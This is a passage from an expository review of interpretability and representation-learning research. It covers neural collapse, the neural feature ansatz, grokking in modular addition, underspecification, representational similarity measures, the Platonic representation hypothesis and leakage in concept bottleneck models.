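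The result is weaker for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues found a solution that is abstract in every hidden layer and proved that it is a local minimum, but not that it is the best solution. Inputs outside the permitted range can also give lower parallelism scores.

### The neural feature ansatz

These results describe activations, mostly in the last hidden layer. Another regularity concerns the weights, and it is supposed to hold in every layer. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), the work of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, proposed that a trained layer amplifies the directions of its input that most affect the network's output. Write h for the input to a layer with weights W, and ∇f for the slopes of the network's output with respect to h. The neural feature ansatz is

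WᵀW ∝ (average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training data)ˢ

for some power s. The left side measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction. The average on the right, called the average gradient outer product, measures how much the output changes when the input moves in that direction.

For example, suppose a linear network must multiply its first input by 4 and its second by 1. The slopes are 4 and 1, so the right side of the formula has entries of 16 and 1 before we take the power. If two layers contribute equally, each multiplies the first input by 2, and WᵀW has entries of 4 and 1, the square roots of 16 and 1. If four layers contribute equally, each multiplies the first input by √2, and the entries are 2 and 1, the fourth roots. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the power is 1/L for linear networks with L layers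 whose starting weights are balanced. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their data arbitrarily well but violate the ansatz.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on 127 classification tasks and proved it in cases where gradient descent trains one layer at a time. The formula also works for kernel methods, which, unlike neural networks, normally have fixed features. Repeatedly reweighting the inputs with the formula and refitting the data raised average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets from 83.7% to 85.1%. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside scaling laws.

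### A relation that follows from the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the conjecture with a relation that they could prove. The proof is short. Training with weight decay of strength λ stops when the gradient for W is zero:

λW + average of (∂ℓ/∂(Wh)) hᵀ = 0

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns the slope with respect to the layer's output into the slope with respect to its input, ∇ₕℓ. Rearranging gives the theorem, known as FACT:

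WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ₕℓ) hᵀ

FACT pairs the slope of the loss with the input, while the ansatz pairs the slope of the output with itself. On two image datasets, FACT generally matched the final weights of networks with five hidden layers more closely than the ansatz did. The two formulas usually agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explained why for a family of kernel methods, where the formulas have the same structure and differ only in how they measure the similarity of two examples.

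FACT and the ansatz also disagree in a constructed example, where a network has to compute 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ but nearly all of its training inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so the ansatz predicts that the weights will favour them. But the network also has to fit the rare other inputs, and because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is fifty times larger, it needs larger weights for x₃ and x₄. After training, FACT's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the actual weights, while the ansatz's was below 0.068.

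FACT holds at any point where the gradient vanishes, including a poor one such as all weights equal to zero, so we can't use it to predict which solution training will reach. It also requires weight decay, and it matches the weights badly for most of training before the fit improves sharply near the end.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed a broader pattern that includes both neural collapse and a version of the ansatz. For each layer, they compared the directions in which the activations vary, the directions in which the loss is most sensitive to the activations, and the directions that the weights amplify. The canonical representation hypothesis is that all three sets of directions match after training, up to an overall scale. Each pair can match at the layer's input and at its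 output, which makes six relations.

Their explanation is a balance of two effects. Gradient noise keeps spreading the activations along the directions to which the loss is sensitive, and weight decay keeps shrinking them. When the two effects cancel, the activations vary only in directions that affect the loss. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in a classifier that fits its data perfectly and whose errors are spread evenly over the classes. The hypothesis also removes an oddity of the ansatz, whose prediction changes when an output is rescaled, even if the loss is adjusted to compensate.

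In the last layers of an image network, the correlations between the matched quantities passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. More weight decay always improved the match in fully connected networks, and deeper layers generally matched better than early ones. But full agreement is rare. The theory applies only when the weights stop fluctuating, and small training batches keep them fluctuating, especially in early layers.

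Where the match fails, Ziyin and colleagues predict that the quantities will be powers of one another. In a six-layer transformer, the variances of the activations were roughly the cube of the gradients' variances in the first layer, the square in the second, and proportional to them from the third on. This fallback makes the hypothesis harder to refute because it allows up to 64 combinations of relations that hold or fail, and layers of the same network can follow different combinations. The theory also covers only fully connected layers.

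### From early layers to late ones

Layers in vision networks detect features in a rough order, although none of these laws determines what a given layer will detect. In the 2014 study by Zeiler and Fergus, the second layer of an image classifier responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects.

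Early layers are also more general than later ones. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the categories of a large image collection into two halves and trained a network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half of the categories. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying more layers lowered accuracy more, partly because later layers had specialised, and partly because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, so new layers could not easily replace one of them.

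The middle layers of a language model often provide the most useful general-purpose representation. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as a summary of a text and tested them on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. The best middle layers beat the last layer by as much as 16%. A likely reason is that training requires the last layer to help predict the next token, and much of what describes a whole passage doesn't help with that.

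*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less, relative to its size, than layers in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer also had much less effect on later computation and on the output. When the researchers fitted linear maps from a shallow model to a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers rather than using the extra layers for new kinds of steps. They also found no sign that the models used more of their depth on questions that required more steps of reasoning.

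### The disputed compression phase

An older theory held that layers discard information about the input as training goes on. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked the mutual information between a layer and the input, and between the layer and the label, in small networks. Both rose at first, but information about the input then fell during a longer second phase. They credited this compression for the networks' ability to generalise. The theory is called the information bottleneck because a good layer would keep only the information needed to predict the label.

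Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the compression depended on the activation function. Researchers had estimated the information by sorting activations into bins. In a simple example of how this can go wrong, a single neuron receives one of eight equally likely inputs (±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and ±0.7) and multiplies it by a weight, and its activation is sorted into bins of width 0.2.

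| Weight | Information in a tanh neuron | Information in a ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 bits | 1.55 bits |
| 30 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the tanh neuron first separates the inputs and then pushes them all towards −1 or +1, where they fall into two bins. The ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out. Saxe and colleagues saw the same difference in whole networks. Tanh networks appeared to compress, while ReLU networks mostly did not, yet could still generalise well. Compression also appeared when training used all the data at every step, which counts against the theory that random noise in the gradient causes it. However, when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks lost information about that part, even though the total information about the input did not fall.

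Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, then showed that the bins had measured the clustering of activations. In a network without noise, activations that move closer together are still different, so the true information doesn't fall. When Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the neurons, which makes the information well defined, they did see compression in some networks, and it came from activations for inputs of the same class moving closer together. Neural collapse is the extreme case of this clustering, and researchers can measure it directly from distances, without estimating information.

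## How far the task determines the internal structure

Whether two networks that do the same task equally well must also match inside depends partly on what "equally well" and "match" mean. The networks can give the same output for every possible input, or only get the same score on a test. They can match in their weights, in which inputs they place close together, or in their mechanism, the steps by which they compute an answer. Neural collapse shows that a task can determine part of a layer's geometry, but it leaves open what each neuron responds to.

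### Differences that make no difference

Two networks can have different weights and yet differ only in the order of their hidden neurons. Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the function the network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion equivalent versions.

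Rescaling a ReLU unit makes no difference either. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z)

so doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output as it was. A unit with incoming weights (0.5, 0.2) and an outgoing weight of 0.6 does the same job as one with (1, 0.4) and 0.3.

Comparing two networks weight by weight shows very little. A more useful comparison tests whether they still differ after allowing for reordering and rescaling of their neurons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights often end up in the same low-loss region once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's. This makes it possible to merge separately trained networks and keep some of the abilities of each.

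### Four detectors for one task

Rumelhart and colleagues found such differences in 1985. In their network for telling a T from a C, where every hidden unit applies the same nine weights to its own patch of the image, separate training runs produced four kinds of detector:

| What the nine weights detect | Effect of a T | Effect of a C |
|---|---|---|
| A lone square at the centre of the patch | One unit turns on | No unit turns on |
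| A vertical bar | One unit receives a total of 2 | No unit receives more than 1 |
| A diagonal bar | Five units turn on | Three units turn on |
| Any part of a letter | 21 units turn off | 20 units turn off |

Reordering the hidden units can't turn one of these networks into another, because the shared weights form a different pattern in each solution. The last detector was the most common, which reflects training's tendency to switch hidden units off first.

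All four detectors classify the training letters correctly, but they would give different answers for other shapes. The centre detector would classify a lone square as a T, because the square can excite the centre of a patch without touching the inhibitory squares around it. The detector in the last row would treat it as a C, because the square switches off only nine units.

### Grokking and addition on a circle

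The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-block transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

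From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds a and b modulo P:

1. It places each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of an angle. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = k × 360°/P.
2. It combines the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
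4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. The table shows the scores for 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock with frequencies 1 and 5.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

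The second frequency raises the right answer's lead over the best wrong one from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers and one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies. Without the five key ones, the network did no better than chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores also explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

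They then tracked the mechanism during training. The network first memorised the training sums. The circular mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low, and that accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Grokking did not occur without regularisation such as weight decay. The network got every training sum right with two very different internal structures, first by memorising and later by adding angles, so the training examples alone didn't determine which structure it used.

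### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even networks that generalise on this task can use different mechanisms. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply values together, as step 2 requires. Others had constant attention, which could only add the two numbers' vectors. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the mechanism above, which they called the clock, and that those with constant attention used a different one, which they called the pizza.

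The pizza mechanism also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points. For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, the points are at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint is in the direction of 210°. For 1 + 1, which also gives 2, both points and their midpoint are at 30°. These directions are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for this, so the network doesn't need to multiply the inputs. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

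The two mechanisms predict different scores for a candidate c:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. For 8 + 6, the right answer scores 0.87 instead of 1. For numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, the right answer scores 0 because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which could belong to any slice. A network can compensate by using other circles on which those numbers are not opposite.

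When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three. They also found that the mechanism switched sharply as they varied the width of the network and the strength of attention. Some networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

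### One algorithm or several

Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are distinct mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that first-layer neurons have nearly the same form in all the architectures they tested. Each neuron's total input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. When the two waves have equal phases, their sum measures how far the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle lies in a particular direction, which is what the pizza mechanism needs.

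McCracken and colleagues describe the whole computation as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows down the candidates, and only one fits both. In a network, each frequency favours a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle. In the sum 8 + 6 above, frequency 1 favours 1, 2 and 3, while frequency 5 favours 7, 2 and 9. Only 2 is in both groups. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer well, and found that trained networks followed this pattern.

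In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The total inputs to neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc in both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

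This weakens modular addition as an example of divergence, but some differences remain. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two numbers' vectors into a network side by side instead of adding them, the neurons' inputs formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that in this case needs four dimensions. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors learns all the possible frequencies, of which there are 29 for addition modulo 59. They do not know why adding a layer or trainable vectors reduces this to a handful.

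Networks also differ in which frequencies they use, and the task doesn't favor one frequency over another. If a + b = c modulo 113, then da + db = dc for any nonzero multiplier d. Multiplying all the numbers by d therefore preserves the addition table but turns one frequency into another. The choice has to come from something else, such as the starting weights or the random sample of training sums.

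Some apparent differences between mechanisms come from the method of analysis. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less orderly mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they also add angles, which becomes visible when the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which the network represents as positions on circles. A very different architecture can also arrive at a similar method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

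### The same picture drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but were trained in different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning that pixel's colour, so a hidden neuron's activations over all the pixels can also be viewed as a picture.

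Kumar and colleagues studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site produced mutated versions of the networks behind them. One of these networks drew a skull, and they used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to draw the same picture. The evolved network built the skull from sensible parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, from separate pieces, and entangled because unrelated parts of the picture affect one another.

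Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite this work as a sign that networks can behave alike without sharing internal structure. It does show that, but it is weaker evidence about what gradient descent does in large models. Training on a single picture doesn't push gradient descent to represent the mouth as one object, because no training example shows the mouth open. The evolved network descended from networks that drew a long series of other pictures, and visitors favoured variations that made sense to them, so its history involved more than the task of drawing one skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have fractured representations too, but their experiment doesn't test this.

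### Equal scores and different answers

Networks with equal test scores don't always compute the same function. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using the same examples and changing only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

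D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in image recognition, language processing and medicine. In image recognition, networks that differed only in their seed scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied more on pixelated ones. A related problem is shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy cue. Every run may rely on the same easy cue, whereas with underspecification the cue can depend on the seed.

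It is hard to tell how much this affects today's largest models, because developers rarely train one twice with only the seed changed. The available evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of 14 to 410 million parameters with several seeds each and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outlying runs. But the BERT models were also consistent on standard tests, and differed only on sentences designed to separate them.

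### Measuring how similar two layers are

The case for convergence rests mostly on comparisons of large models, whose layers differ in width and have no matching neurons. Researchers therefore compare how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, subtract the average activations and compute the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs i and j. If these dot products are Aᵢⱼ in one network and Bᵢⱼ in the other, then

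CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their overall size and orientation. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect it. Rescaling a single ReLU unit does, however, so CKA can report a difference between two networks that compute the same function.

Another measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, this is the share of its k closest inputs in one layer that are also among its k closest in the other. If the layers are unrelated, the overlap is about k/n on average, where n is the number of inputs compared.

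The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and we show it two cats, two dogs and two trucks.

| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in network A | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 20 and 21 |
| Activations in network B | 0 and 1 | 20 and 21 | 10 and 11 |

Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 100% for k = 1. But network A places dogs between cats and trucks while network B doesn't, and the CKA between the networks is only 0.25.

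A third method, model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple trained layer in between. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible after that layer's simple transformation. According to Huh and colleagues, early work on image recognition found that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) stitched together models that predict how an environment will change, and several of the combined models could still plan well.

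### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called it the "platonic representation", after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows of a more fundamental reality. In their account, pictures and text are both projections of the same world, so a capable model of either should recover its structure.

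"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares language models with vision models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then measuring how many nearest neighbours each picture and its caption have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, even though they had been trained only on text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

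Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have fewer options.
- Larger models are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. At its optimum, the dot product of two observations' vectors is, up to a constant,

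log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, this is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and every picture and caption belongs to exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so both models learn the same similarities. For example, Huh and colleagues found that colour representations learned from which colours occur together in photographs, and from how words occur together in text, both roughly match how people perceive colours.

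The idealised assumption fails for most real data. A caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, and a picture can't fully convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that representations in robotics have not converged to the same extent and that specialised systems may never do so. The highest overlap they found between vision and language models was 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement and about 0.01 is chance. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak.

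### Convergence depends on the measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with model size even when representations have nothing in common. Wider layers have higher CKA by chance if the number of inputs stays the same. Researchers also usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. For example, a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs.

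To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with the wrong captions at random and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold τ that such random pairings rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

The correction reduces a CKA of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 to 0.14. After it was applied, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on distances or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

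Koepke and colleagues questioned the agreement on neighbours too. The original experiment used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. With 15 million pairs, the nearest neighbour of a car picture in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model may be a caption about the same model of car. For one pair of models, the overlap between the two sets of ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008.

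A larger collection makes the test stricter, so some drop is expected. But two vision models or two language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. Finer agreement is therefore possible, but vision models don't show it with language models. When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable, which suggests that these models share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words. The original trend also didn't continue in recent language models ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly held for tests closer to predicting text.

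*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links and checked how many links two models shared. More capable models shared more, but the trend weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one.

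Shi and colleagues also doubt that the calibrated results rule out convergence in the overall arrangement, and they consider the question open. The correction for choosing the best pair of layers can hide a trend, because the threshold rises with the effective number of dimensions. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, calibrated CKA still rose with size.

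### The argument from convergence

If capable networks converge, it is tempting to conclude that the task determines what is inside them. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. As networks become more capable, their representations become more alike.
2. They become more alike because their data describe the same world.
3. Networks with similar representations also compute in similar ways.
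4. Therefore, a broad enough task determines a network's internal structure.

There is strong evidence that representations become more alike in models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families on captions of pictures within a single category, and the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Representations in vision and language models match on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

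It is less clear that the shared world is the cause. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data would also produce agreement on categories. Huh and colleagues mention two other possible reasons, researchers' preference for human-like systems and the limits of available hardware. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the choice of test inputs matters too. In the skull experiment, a different training process led to a different internal structure for the same output. Researchers could separate these causes by training models with different architectures and objectives on data that describe the same world but don't overlap.

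The weakest step is from similar representations to similar computation. CKA and neighbour overlap compare activations, not the steps that produced them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that such measures can't determine which of several correlated properties a network represents, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Two networks might both group photographs of cows, one because of the animals and the other because of the grass. They would look alike on every measure unless the test images included cows without grass, such as cows on a beach.

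The conclusion is therefore too strong, but how much too strong depends on the level of description. A test score doesn't determine a network's function, as the BERT experiment shows, unless the test covers every possible input. Modular addition allows such a test, and every network that gets all 12,769 sums right has the same input–output table. These networks also seem to share broadly the same mechanism across architectures, placing numbers on circles and combining several frequencies to single out the answer. The particular frequencies, their number and the neurons that carry them still vary. Geometry converges for broad categories, and for much finer distinctions when the models learn from the same kind of data. Researchers have mostly compared geometry in large models, because tracing mechanisms takes far more work. Nobody yet knows whether two large language models that place an input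 near the same neighbours also reach their answers by the same steps.

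## Why internal structure is hard to specify in advance

If the task leaves part of a network's internal structure open, the designer could try to settle it before training starts. The argument that this is hard has four steps:

1. A loss on outputs constrains only what the network does on its training data.
2. Many different internal structures produce that behaviour.
3. A designer who wants a particular structure has to write it down, as an architecture, as labels for hidden units or as an extra term in the loss.
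4. For most abilities, nobody knows what to write.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) states the argument's conclusion, that "manual specification of network internals is likely infeasible". The variety of solutions that networks find for the same task supports the first two steps of the argument. The other two depend on how well attempts to specify structure have worked.

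### A constraint that worked

Rumelhart and colleagues described a successful attempt on a very small scale in 1985. They trained a network of three or five units to move a pattern two places to the left in two time steps, with units that drop off the left end reappearing on the right. The training data gave the patterns at the start and the end, but not the one in between. At least two methods give the right result:

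| Method | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one place each time | 100 | 001 | 010 |
| Shift by one place and invert each time | 100 | 110 | 010 |

When Rumelhart and colleagues forced all the biases to be negative, the network always learned the plain shift. Without that constraint, it could also learn to invert the pattern or to pass through more complicated states. Inverting requires 000 to become 111, which the constraint prevents because a unit with a negative bias stays off when it receives no input.

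Researchers can write a constraint on a network's internal structure when they can already describe the method they want it to use. Nobody has a comparable description of how a network should recognise a face or continue a paragraph.

### Sharing weights across positions

Designers can sometimes specify part of a structure without knowing the rest. Convolutional layers are an example. For a one-dimensional input and patches of three, the activation at position i is

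aᵢ = f(w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b)

In a convolutional layer, if the input moves one place to the right, the activations also move one place to the right, whatever the weights are. The designer can therefore guarantee that a detector works the same way everywhere without deciding what it detects.

To train a layer that uses the same weights at every position, Rumelhart and colleagues combined the weight changes that backpropagation gave for each position and changed every copy by the same amount. Anything the network learned at one position then applied at all the others. Sharing also reduces the number of weights. A layer with one unit for each three-by-three patch of a 28 × 28 image needs nine shared weights, whereas a fully connected layer with the same 676 units needs 529,984.

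Weight sharing made a network for telling a T from a C use the same detector at every position, but separate runs still produced four different detectors. A shared detector also cannot specialise by position, which would be useful for pictures that always have sky at the top. The designer has to know beforehand that position doesn't matter, which is easy for letters, but few abilities have such an obvious symmetry.

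### Hidden units with names

Rumelhart and colleagues also suggested that a teacher could help a stuck network by giving it "hints", meaning desired values for intermediate stages. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply this idea to a whole layer. Each training example is labeled with a class, such as a bird species, and a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has a red wing. One part of the network predicts the concepts, and a second part predicts the class from those predictions alone. A person can then read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

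*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the classifier to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the classifier to its predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once to a weighted sum of their losses.

But a concept unit usually outputs a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. The same paper describes a test in which a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts. Suppose these are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". With true yes-or-no values, a classifier can get every 3 and 4 right but has to guess for the other eight digits, so its expected accuracy is 60%. If the units output probabilities, an 8 might get 0.02 for "this is a 3" and a 6 only 0.001. A classifier can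 use such differences to recognise digits other than 3 and 4, an effect researchers call information leakage.

Joint training actively encourages leakage. Let c be a concept's label, ĉ the activation of its logistic unit and λ the weight of the concept loss. With a cross-entropy loss, the label contributes an error signal of λ(ĉ − c), and the classifier contributes a further signal g. If the network can adjust each example separately, the two cancel when

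ĉ = c − g/λ

Suppose λ = 1 and two birds both have the concept, so c = 1. If g is 0.05 for the first bird and slightly negative for the second, the unit settles at 0.95 for the first and close to 1 for the second. Both predictions count as correct, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the birds apart.

High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't show that the units mean what their names suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the unit for "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper also proposes a measure of leakage. It ranks the concepts from least to most relevant to the class and calculates, at each point in the ranking, how much better, if at all, the learned concepts up to that point predict the class than the true labels do. The leakage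 is the average of this excess over the ranking.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a unit contains more information about the class than its concept label does, that is, I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). In inter-concept leakage, a unit contains extra information about other concepts.

One fix is to round each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to the classifier. This removes the small differences in probability, but it also discards the network's uncertainty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a more principled goal, that each representation should contain all the information about its concept and nothing else. It also warns that a popular variant tends to leak more information because it gives each concept a whole vector to improve accuracy.

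Other designs add a side channel for information that the named concepts leave out. According to *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), researchers have struggled to interpret what this channel carries and to keep it separate from the concepts. If the named concepts are not enough for the task, the designer has to accept either lower accuracy or some unnamed information. Labels can ensure that a unit carries a concept, but a further constraint is needed to keep other information out of that unit.

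### Separate factors without labels

Other researchers tried to obtain meaningful units without labels. They assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate the data, and trained networks to represent each factor separately. Such a representation is called disentangled. The usual method adds a loss term that encourages the units to be statistically independent.

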